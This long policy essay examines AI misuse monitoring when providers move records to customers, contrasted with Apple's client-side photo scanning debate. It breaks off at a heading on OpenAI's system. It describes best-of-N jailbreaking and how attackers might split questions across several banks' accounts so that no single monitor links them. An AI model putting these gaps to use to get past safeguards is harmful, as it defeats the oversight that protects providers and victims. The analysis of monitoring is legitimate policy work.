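# Who sees misuse when AI safety monitoring runs on the customer's machines

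## Where AI models run and how their misuse is monitored

Companies that develop large AI models mostly sell them as a service. The model runs in a data centre, where it receives requests (prompts) from a customer's software over the internet and sends back answers. The provider is the company that develops the model or serves it to others, and the customer, or deployer, is the organisation that uses it. Providers check this traffic for signs of serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons work, a practice usually called misuse monitoring. They have generally done this on their own servers, with their own copies of what customers typed. In 2026 two of the largest providers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began moving these records to the customer, along with part of the ability to see what they show. Some models already run without any monitoring by a provider.

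Suppose a bank has an account with an AI provider, used by several thousand staff. On Monday, someone on that account asks about a weakness in another company's software. On Wednesday, someone asks about remote access in a new conversation. On Friday, someone asks which security tools would detect it. The bank's own security team might routinely ask any of these questions, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. The person asking could be an employee or a stranger with a stolen access key.

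The bank is invented, but the sequence of questions is close to one that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The stolen key is also realistic, since Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials taken from business customers.

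### How misuse monitoring works

A provider that keeps records might notice misuse. Its checks start with classifiers, which are AI models that only sort text into harmful and harmless. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic runs several classifiers at once alongside a conversation with Claude, its main model, with each classifier looking for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can give Claude extra instructions to steer the answer away from, for example, working malware. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without using too much computing power or blocking much innocent work. They therefore have to let the bank's Monday question through, and they should, because most people who ask it are doing defensive work.

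Detecting misuse spread over many interactions requires stored records. By default, OpenAI keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Software can then search such logs for patterns across sessions and accounts. One of Anthropic's methods is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model condenses each interaction into a short summary and a further pass analyses an account's summaries together. Anthropic uses this for possible cyber misuse, where the harm may be visible only in aggregate. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with normal usage, looking for signs such as sudden spikes, and check their findings against outside reports of attacks.

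Some attacks are visible only as a pattern across many prompts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Three hundred of these prompts in an hour are recognizable as an attack, even though any one of them may look like a clumsy question.

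Human reviewers get involved late and see little. Anthropic says that by default none of its employees can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, first has an AI model review a sample of suspicious traffic, then brings in staff where necessary. After review, the provider can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. Google Cloud may first ask the customer to explain. In the bank's case this could be the most useful step, because the bank may not know that someone else has its key.

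### What zero data retention takes away

Many customers will not let an AI provider keep their prompts and responses. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store either after answering a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms have practical reasons to want this. Businesses that Anthropic consulted said they may have to notify clients and sign new contracts for each outside company that holds their data. Strict rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal papers.

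Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers can still check single requests, but nearly all later monitoring is lost because analysis across sessions and human review both need stored data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction on its own.

Providers may still keep some flagged data under zero data retention (ZDR). If an automated system flags a ZDR customer's session, Anthropic may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. A provider can also act on repeated flags without keeping the text behind them. Microsoft reserves the right to limit a customer's access after signs of severe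 or recurring abuse, even where it has agreed not to store prompts for human review. These measures don't help in the bank's case, because if no single question triggers a classifier, there is no flagged text to keep and there are no repeated flags to count. Only the bank could then connect the week's questions, provided it keeps its own logs and someone reads them.

It is hard to say how much real misuse gets through this gap. Anthropic thought it enough to change its terms, and since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company predicted that customers would dislike the rule but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic probably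 believes this, since it expects to lose business over the rule. OpenAI, which competes for the same customers, describes the same weakness in single-request checks and disagrees only about how to fix it. Neither company said in its announcement how many attacks stored logs had revealed that classifiers missed. The reasoning is sound, but for now the only evidence of how much it matters in practice is the providers' word.

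Anthropic has also made an exception to its own rule. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can temporarily return to ZDR on the publicly available Covered Models while the company rolls out a system that keeps the records in the customer's own storage. On Amazon's cloud, the exception lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some of the most heavily regulated customers are therefore running very capable models under the arrangement that Anthropic considers insufficient.

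### Six arrangements and five questions

Retention is only one of the things that vary. To find out who would notice the bank's bad week, one has to ask five questions:

- Where does detection run?
- Who holds the records? Holding them means custody: control over where they sit, who has the encryption keys and who may delete them.
- Who sets the rules about what counts as misuse?
- Who receives the alert, meaning the message a monitor produces when it detects possible misuse? An alert may include the offending text or only a label.
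- Who can act on it, whether by blocking a request, closing an account or walking over to someone's desk?

The table shows how misuse is usually monitored for six ways of running a model. "Weights" are the trained numbers that make up a model. The developer keeps closed weights secret, while anyone can download open ones.

| Arrangement | Where detection runs | Who holds the records | Who sets the rules | Who receives the alert | Who can act |
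|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-hosted, with retention | Provider's servers, on single requests and stored logs | Provider, often for 30 days | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Provider-hosted, zero retention | Provider's servers, on single requests only | Nobody at the provider, flagged content aside | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Provider-hosted, records held by the customer | Automated systems under the provider's rules, using the customer's records | Customer | Provider | Customer; OpenAI also gets a category and severity | Customer investigates; provider can restrict access |
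| Served by a cloud company as data processor | Cloud company's servers | Cloud company | Cloud company and model provider | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Closed weights on the customer's premises or cut off from the internet | Customer's side, if anywhere | Customer's side | Provider, by contract | Customer's side, if anyone | Customer |
| Open weights on the customer's own machines | Wherever the customer puts it, if anywhere | Customer, if it keeps any | Customer, in practice | Customer, if it runs a monitor | Customer |

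The third row describes the two new systems of 2026, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. The bank's own security team would get the alert under either system.

The row for cloud companies covers the most varied arrangements. A data processor is a company that handles data on a customer's behalf, and when a bank rents a model through a cloud company, the processor may or may not be the firm that built the model. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. To use Claude Fable 5 there under the standard terms, a customer must switch on a setting that lets AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have its own staff review them. AWS's *Data retention* explains that the model's provider, Anthropic, requires human review as a condition of access but never receives the content. For OpenAI's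 closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and it exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this retention too.

Knowing which cloud hosts a model is not enough to tell a customer, such as a bank, who might read its prompts. At Microsoft, that depends on the model. Microsoft promises that prompts to the OpenAI models it hosts are not available to OpenAI, and its own employees do any human review. Claude is sold through the same Microsoft service, Foundry, but Anthropic is the data processor for it. Google's arrangement is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers that to use Claude Fable 5 they must agree to share retained data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, whereas Anthropic states that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic views the data without removing it from Google's cloud, but neither company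 says so explicitly.

A closed-weight model can run on the customer's premises. Google made its Gemini models generally available this way in August 2025, in an air-gapped version with no internet connection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). In a separate connected version, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, Google supplies and manages the software, and the model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed compartments whose memory the processor encrypts. The customer therefore can't read everything on the hardware, even though it owns it. In the air-gapped version, the software can't send Google live alerts about anything it detects.

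### When the answers come apart

The five questions need separate answers, because whoever builds a monitor does not necessarily see what it finds. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US national security agencies, is an example. The details came out in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The monitor cannot block anything or change what the model does. Anthropic's usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court describes that policy as a purely contractual limit that the company has no technical means to enforce.

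Although detection runs and rules exist, Anthropic, which wrote the rules, cannot directly see whether anyone is breaking them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in telling a court that it could not interfere with military systems. The government had the opposite interest, because its risk assessment had relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access, but it backed away from that claim. Because both sides of the lawsuit accept that Anthropic lacks this access, the evidence for it is about as strong as evidence on classified systems gets.

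By contrast, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for the same department, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates and OpenAI staff who hold security clearances. The company argues that this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. This is a firm's account of its own contract, published the day after the government broke with its rival, and outsiders cannot check how much activity the classifiers cover. But OpenAI is right that a provider that wants to verify use for itself must keep control of the detector, or at least access to what it reports.

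"On the customer's machines" can therefore mean at least three things. The customer may hold only the records, as in Anthropic's new system, where the bank controls the keys and access rules but can keep its logs in storage rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer may host the detector, as with Claude Gov's risk scores, or the whole model. These differences affect enforcement. A provider that has given up the records but still runs the model can refuse the next request. It can no longer do so once a complete working copy sits on an isolated network or the weights are open.

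The older dispute over scanning phones, best known from Apple's plan to check photos on people's iPhones, is a useful comparison because it also involved one party designing a check that runs on another party's device. Participants debated whether such a check would spread to new purposes and whether the device's owner could defeat it. The answers to both questions may be different when the owner is a bank rather than an individual.

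## What client-side scanning was meant to do and why it was opposed

Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's phone or laptop (the "client") instead of the company's server, before encryption or after decryption, and reporting matches to someone else. Governments and companies became interested in it because of end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use. Only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the company that carries it can't read it, and neither can a hacker who breaks into the company or a police officer who brings it a warrant.

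The company also can't check the message for anything illegal. Many large platforms look for child sexual abuse images on their servers with a perceptual hash, a program that reduces an image to a short fingerprint that still matches if someone resizes or re-encodes the image. The server compares each fingerprint with lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, kept by child-protection organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US. Under end-to-end encryption the server has only scrambled data, so it can't make this comparison.

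Losing these checks would matter. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, say that NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021, but this greatly overstates the number of offenders because many reports concern images that people passed on in disgust or as a bad joke. The British figures are more useful. The UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports that year, and such reports led police to arrest or formally interview over 6,500 people and safeguard over 8,700 children. Nobody can say how many of these cases police would have found anyway, but scanning on servers clearly leads them to real offenders.

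Client-side scanning would move the comparison to the phone, where the picture is still readable. The encryption stays technically intact, but someone outside the conversation can still learn what is in it. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy-enhancing technologies, argues that scanning violates privacy and warns that such a system may spread to new purposes.

### Apple's design

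Police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for client-side scanning since 2018, but Apple was the first to propose a concrete design, according to Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in our pockets*, the best-known critique of the idea. Apple announced its plan in August 2021. It covered only photos on their way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, so anyone who switched that service off would have escaped the scan. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the outline, and Apple (2021), in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, fills in the details. The system was to work like this:

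1. **Hash list.** Child-safety organisations under at least two different governments supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple keeps only the fingerprints that organisations in two countries have both supplied, encrypts the list and builds it into the operating system. Every user in the world gets the same list, and Apple publishes a checksum so that people can confirm this.
2. **Matching on the phone.** Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash and compares it with the encrypted list. The comparison uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone itself.
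3. **Voucher.** The phone puts the hidden result into an encrypted "safety voucher", along with the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo, and uploads it with the photo. It also makes some dummy vouchers, so that Apple can't count the matches of people who have only a few.
4. **Threshold.** Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only once an account has enough of them. This relies on secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless below a set number. Apple planned to start at 30.
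5. **Human review.** The servers check the low-resolution copies against a second, independent hash. An Apple reviewer then looks at them.
6. **Report.** If the reviewer confirms that the images show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

The phone's owner therefore has the scanner and the list but never learns the result, whereas a bank using one of the new AI systems gets the alert itself.

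### Why thirty matches

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and got three false matches. To be safe, it then assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of at least one false match. If 100 million people had libraries of that size, about a million would have a false match, and a system that flagged people after a single match would need many reviewers.

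Requiring 30 matches makes a false alarm far less likely. If errors occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* false matches is about λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the average number expected. For the person with 10,000 photos, the chance of even two or more false matches is about 1 in 20,000. The table shows the chances at 30 matches, using Apple's pessimistic error rate.

| Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 30 |
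|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | About 4 in 10⁹³ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | About 1.4 in 10³³ |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99% | About 1 in 35 trillion |

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion, and said it had assumed photo libraries larger than any real one. The promise follows from Apple's assumptions.

The weakest assumption is that false matches are independent of each other. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* points out that outsiders know nothing about the photos Apple used in its test, and that NeuralHash may produce more false matches for some kinds of image than for others. Someone with thousands of photos of an error-prone kind would be more likely to be wrongly flagged. Still, the safety margin is large. With 10,000 photos, the error rate would have to rise to about 1 in 1,700 before the chance of 30 false matches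 reached one in a trillion.

This arithmetic applies only to accidental false matches. An attacker who can make innocent-looking images with the right fingerprints can cross the threshold every time with thirty of them. This was a realistic worry, because an early version of NeuralHash was already present in iPhones. Abelson and colleagues report that outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer it, and that within 48 hours of the code's publication anonymous people had made images that matched chosen targets and released a toolkit for making more. Getting the images onto a victim's phone might not be hard either, because as of 2023 WhatsApp saved received pictures to the phone's photo library by default.

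The attacker would still need the fingerprint of an image on Apple's encrypted list, which probably means getting hold of a known abuse image. Apple's second hash and human reviewers were also meant to catch this attack, and a reviewer who sees thirty pictures of a dog will presumably not report anyone. But reviewers can't help someone whose enemy has planted real abuse images, because then the match is correct. People already send such images to journalists and then report the journalists to the authorities. AI monitoring has a similar problem with stolen access keys, because the misuse is real but the account's owner didn't commit it.

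### The case against

The critique first appeared two months after Apple's announcement, in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography. They think Apple put some of the best people in the field on the problem and still failed to produce a safe design, and they take this as evidence that no safe design exists. Their case has four main premises.

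One objection is that client-side scanning **searches people without suspicion**. Police normally need a reason to search someone, and often a warrant. Searches are also expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and the group counts this expense as a protection because it forces the police to choose whom to investigate. A scanner on every phone searches everyone, all the time, for almost no money, so the group calls it bulk surveillance even if the phone reports only matches. They consider it easier to reconcile human rights law with scanning one suspect's device after a court order.

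This premise depends on the phone being a private place. Abelson and colleagues define a "client" by whether people intend the system as a private space, so a file server at home counts but a public blog doesn't, even if its author hosts it personally. They leave rented cloud storage, where a bank might well keep its AI logs, as a grey area. More importantly, Apple's plan would have extended searching to a device that people regarded as their own, whereas the AI systems of 2026 take records away from providers that were already checking them. A bank that accepts one of these systems is probably giving outsiders less access than the standard terms would. The objection is therefore much weaker for business customers, although the bank's staff may feel differently about their employer reading the logs. It would become strong again if a law required a monitor in every open-weight model that people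 run at home.

A related complaint is that **owners lose control of their devices**. Unlike antivirus software, which scans a computer for its owner, a client-side scanner works against the owner. Owners can't inspect what it is looking for, because the list is encrypted and the images behind it are illegal to possess. Only a policy decision limits the list to abuse images, and a software update could extend scanning to text or speech. Critics call this spread to new purposes function creep, and many consider it the greatest danger. Even without it, owners have to trust the software company, the organisations that supply the list and anyone able to pressure them. A bank has to trust its AI provider too, but it has lawyers, a contract and usually a choice of providers.

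The group also argues that a scanner creates new openings for attackers. These include governments that misuse their legal powers, criminals or corrupt employees who break in, and people close to the victim, such as a violent partner. One example is Green Dam, a filter that China's government required on every PC sold in the country from 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Its many security holes let any website a user visited take over the computer.

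Green Dam was very bad software, so it would be unfair to judge Apple's plan by it. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that Apple's scanner, which wouldn't have had unrestricted access to the phone, was much less open to this sort of attack. Still, every scanner adds code that someone has to maintain, and an attacker who gets into the update system can reach every device at once. The same is true of AI monitoring software on a customer's network, though a professional security team may be watching there.

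Finally, **guilty people can evade the scan**. They can turn off iCloud Photos, switch to another app or alter their images. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, which the critique cites, almost invisible changes hid 99.9% of the images from perceptual hashes. Making the hashes loose enough to catch the altered images would have flagged too many innocent ones for anyone to review. Apple hid the match result from the phone, but this gives limited protection because an offender with a copy of the hash program can keep altering a picture until its fingerprint changes, without seeing the list.

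If all four premises are right, client-side scanning intrudes on everyone and catches only careless offenders. However, there seem to be a lot of careless offenders. Facebook alone reported over 20 million suspected cases in a single year, even though large platforms are widely known to scan for this material. Most offenders may not evade a scanner, even though a skilled person can.

### The case for

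Ian Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In their paper, which they said was not government policy, they argued that the whole debate had concentrated on offenders who swap known images and had neglected the other problems. The paper describes seven patterns of online abuse. In one of them, grooming, an adult wins a child's trust and persuades the child to send explicit pictures or to meet.

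Evasion matters much less for grooming, because the scanner can run on the child's phone and the child has no reason to install a doctored app. Levy and Robinson suggest a language model that runs entirely on the phone, looks for signs of grooming and warns the child, who can then choose to report the conversation. They would consider automatic reports in some cases, such as when a meeting is imminent. But in the basic version nothing leaves the phone unless the child agrees, which also answers much of the complaint about losing control.

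This is the defenders' best argument, and it applies well to AI. Whether people will tamper with a monitor depends on whom it protects. A bank whose access key was stolen wants the monitor to work because the bank is a victim, while a company whose managers ordered a cyberattack has a strong reason to disable it. Anyone who claims that customer-side monitoring works or doesn't work needs to specify which kind of customer they mean.

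Levy and Robinson have shorter answers to the other objections:

- **False matches:** A moderator at the platform, NCMEC and the national police agency normally each check a report before anyone investigates. (They admit that a few platforms skip their part.)
- **A widening list:** Child-protection organisations could agree on a single list and publish a cryptographic summary of it that changes if anyone alters an entry. The scanner would reject any other list, and independent auditors could inspect the images.
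- **New security holes:** Antivirus programs and operating systems already have more power over a device than a scanner in a messaging app would. The app's own developers would write and update the scanner, as they do the rest of the app.

The answer on security holes is reasonable, though it mostly shows that people already live with similar risks. The proposal for the list has a more serious weakness, because a published summary proves that everybody has the same list but not that the list finds only abuse images. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could get around an audit by altering a real abuse image until its fingerprint matches that of, say, a photo of the Tiananmen protests. An auditor who looks at the source images will see only child abuse, but the scanner will flag people who have the protest photo.

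Apple's two-country rule helps only if the two countries aren't cooperating, and the critics ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes. If they did, the main protection would again be the human reviewer, who should reject the case on seeing, say, a photo of a protest. Apple promised to refuse any request to report people for anything except child abuse, but it might have kept that promise only in some countries. The critics note that it had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

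Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher and one of the fourteen authors, replied separately to Levy and Robinson in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). Computer Weekly's *Protecting children by scanning encrypted messages is ‘magical thinking’, says Cambridge professor* reports his warning about "a government search engine in all our devices". He also objected that language models make too many mistakes to detect grooming. That objection is weaker now because language models are far better at working out what a conversation is about. But messaging services carry billions of messages a day, so a model that wrongly flags one in a thousand would still produce millions of false alarms.

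Defenders also have a legal argument, which Paul Rosenzweig discusses in *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, published in Lawfare the year before Apple's announcement. In *Illinois v. Caballes*, the US Supreme Court considered a sniff by a drug-detection dog, a search that could reveal only contraband. Defenders argue that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, so a search that exposes nothing else invades nobody's privacy. Matching images against a list of illegal ones looks a lot like that kind of search.

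Rosenzweig himself concludes that client-side scanning is not ready for adoption. He thinks courts might well reject the comparison, particularly if the government made scanning compulsory, and he notes that moving from pictures to words would be a significant change of policy. The argument is nearly useless for AI monitoring because there is no list of illegal prompts. A monitor has to judge what someone intends, as with the three questions on the bank's account, and it will inevitably examine a lot of innocent work.

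Levy and Robinson also doubt that police could act on a report that a system has flagged someone as suspicious if the report doesn't include the content that was flagged. Surveillance and arrests require evidence, and a suspicion score alone almost certainly isn't enough. This is a problem for any AI monitoring system that sends an outsider only a label, as OpenAI's does, because an investigator would have to get the content from the customer.

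### What happened to the proposals

Customers, privacy advocates and some of Apple's own employees criticized the company, ITPro reported in *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and had abandoned it by December 2022, later citing the risk of demands to scan for other things. Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing its design before launch. Outsiders could find the weaknesses only because Apple had explained the design in such detail.

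Governments continued to pursue scanning without Apple. *Chatcontrol or Child Protection?*, an October 2022 post by Anderson on Light Blue Touchpaper, warned that both the UK's Online Safety Bill and a proposed EU regulation would create powers to order scanning on phones. The British bill became law in 2023 as the Online Safety Act, which lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. The Act doesn't mention client-side scanning by name, but it is hard to see how else an end-to-end encrypted service could comply without giving up its encryption.

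The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 raised the same difficulty. It would have required services to detect both known and new abuse images, and it endorsed end-to-end encryption without explaining how a service could offer encryption and still detect the images. EU governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages from the negotiating position they adopted in November 2025, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Opponents replied that the new text would still push companies into scanning "voluntarily".

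By late 2026, negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the regulation, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The remaining dispute is about messages that companies can already read. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes it as a choice between letting services scan all users voluntarily and making them scan suspects. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported in November that the European Parliament wants targeted scanning with a judge's approval, and that the Commission and the national governments disagree. Talks in September had already failed on this question.

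In the meantime, a temporary law adopted in July 2026 allows voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. The day before, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament and one of the regulation's most persistent opponents. The next round of negotiations is scheduled for 8 December.

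## How Anthropic and OpenAI check records that the customer holds

Unlike Apple, which wanted to add a check to phones that had none, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to keep checks they already ran. In 2026 both adopted much the same compromise, in which the customer stores the conversations and automated systems still scan them under the provider's rules.

### From the 30-day rule to a compromise

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 first covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, so Anthropic offers it more widely. Anthropic said its classifiers can find some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by looking across many requests.

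The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, so the bank couldn't avoid it by buying Claude through Amazon. But it could limit the effect, because retention is set separately for each workspace, a compartment of a customer's account. The bank could turn retention on for its programmers and leave it off for its lawyers, who would then have to use less capable models.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected to the rule because it made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information. They mostly accepted that somebody should look for misuse. Anthropic says the businesses already monitored their own staff and wanted help monitoring AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. They disliked having an outside company hold the records and its employees read them.

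On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and pointedly said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let a provider keep their content. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards thirteen days later, on 1 September. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. If so, it almost certainly began the work before OpenAI's preview.

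Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers. Their approval is good evidence of what a big bank will accept, but much weaker evidence that the design suits a small software firm, which may have nobody to read the alerts.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It now lists Private Safety Processing among its standard data controls and refers customers to the white paper. The system has therefore evidently moved beyond a preview, although the list gives no launch date.

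### One request through Anthropic's system

Suppose the bank has adopted Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and the unknown person on its account asks Wednesday's question about remote access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the beta version, and Anthropic's documentation adds some details. The request takes this route:

1. **Answer.** Claude runs on the provider's servers and has to read the question to answer it. Classifiers check this single request, as they do under ordinary zero data retention.
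2. **Record.** The system transfers the prompt and the response to storage that the bank controls, such as an account with Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's name for the data that goes to the customer's storage is Sealed Safety Data.
3. **Keys and access.** The bank decides who may open the records, keeps a log of who does, and can encrypt them with its own keys.
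4. **Analysis.** Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the bank's traffic. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an access key.
5. **Alert.** If the three questions together look like preparation for a break-in, the system creates a Safety Case. The bank's security team can fetch it from storage or through a programming interface, and can feed it into the software it already uses to track security alerts.
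6. **Review.** The bank's own staff investigate. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

A Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses, even though the alert goes to the one party that is allowed to see them. Leaving the text out makes sense because a bank's alert-tracking software may be open to many more people than its legal files are. The case presumably identifies the conversations concerned, because otherwise the security team would have to search a month of logs for them.

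Anthropic's retention page doesn't define "sealed". The word may mean only that the records are encrypted, or it may mean that the bank can't alter them without leaving a trace. Anyone who later had to rely on the records would need to know which. The announcement also doesn't give the length of the rolling window. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. But if the bank deleted its logs every night, a monitor couldn't connect a question asked on Monday with one asked on Friday, so Anthropic presumably requires some minimum period.

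Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers storage in the customer's cloud, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A company could therefore hold its own records and still allow Anthropic's reviewers to look at them, so knowing that a company uses the product isn't enough to tell who can read its conversations.

Anthropic says the options don't affect Claude's behaviour, price or rate limits, but customers who use them do lose some features. On Anthropic's own platform, they can't submit new batch jobs, which are large sets of requests that Claude answers later, or use the company's service for hosting agents. A customer that uses its own encryption key with one of the most capable models also loses structured outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format. The reason is fairly clear at least for batch jobs and hosted agents, since Anthropic would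 have to store the customer's material while the work was in progress.

Several other features stay switched on but fall outside the arrangement, and the documentation warns customers not to rely on the system to block them. For example, if one of the bank's programmers uploads a file through Anthropic's file service, Anthropic keeps that file until someone deletes it or it expires. If the file contains client data, the bank could sincerely but wrongly tell its clients that no AI company holds their data.

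It is also unclear how much Anthropic itself learns about misuse. The announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. Under its older zero-retention agreements, though, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, and it may well still do this for the checks on single requests. But it may not count a customer's Safety Cases, in which case it could run the detector for months without knowing that the detector raises flags for one customer every day.

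### The two-year clause

The clause that lets Anthropic keep flagged sessions for up to two years could undo part of this arrangement. The clause does not name or exempt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but Anthropic's retention page treats the new system as a type of zero data retention, so the clause, read literally, would cover it.

That reading may be wrong. The page lists flagged content as an exception to the older form of zero retention and to the arrangement for health data, but it lists no such exception for the new system. The claim that nobody keeps copies after the transfer also counts against that reading. Both statements could be true if a classifier flags a single prompt and Anthropic copies it before the transfer.

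Anthropic probably wrote the clause for the older arrangement and hasn't revised it. If the company kept the conversations that looked suspicious, its staff might hold a law firm's most sensitive papers, which is what these customers objected to. This is only a guess about Anthropic's intentions, though, and the company's guide to customer-held encryption keys also mentions material that Anthropic "can preserve outside your key". A bank that cares about this should get the exemption in writing.

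### When Amazon or Google runs the checks

Anthropic doesn't always run the monitor. Pogorelec reports that when a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through the version on Google Cloud that Google manages, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and all the data stays inside that company's environment. Anthropic is the data processor for other versions of Claude on both clouds. The names are confusingly similar (Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's service, while Claude on Amazon Bedrock is Amazon's), so a buyer needs to check which one the contract covers. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

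In the Bedrock version, Amazon may run both the model and the monitor and own the disks that hold the bank's records. The bank still has custody of the records, but its control is legal and cryptographic, not physical.

Splitting up the records may also make some attacks harder to see. OpenAI warns that attackers can coordinate across accounts, and Anthropic gives the same reason for storing data. Suppose a group steals access keys from three banks and asks one of the week's questions through each bank's account. Under the old rule, Anthropic could compare all three conversations on its own servers, but under the new rule each bank holds only a single question that looks harmless.

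A monitor with access to all three banks' records could still make the connection, but neither company's announcement describes comparing records across customers. Reporting the connection would also be awkward, because a useful alert to the first bank would have to reveal something about the other two. And if one bank bought Claude from Amazon and another from Google, no single company would run the monitor for both. The companies have said little about this drawback of moving the records.

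### One request through OpenAI's system

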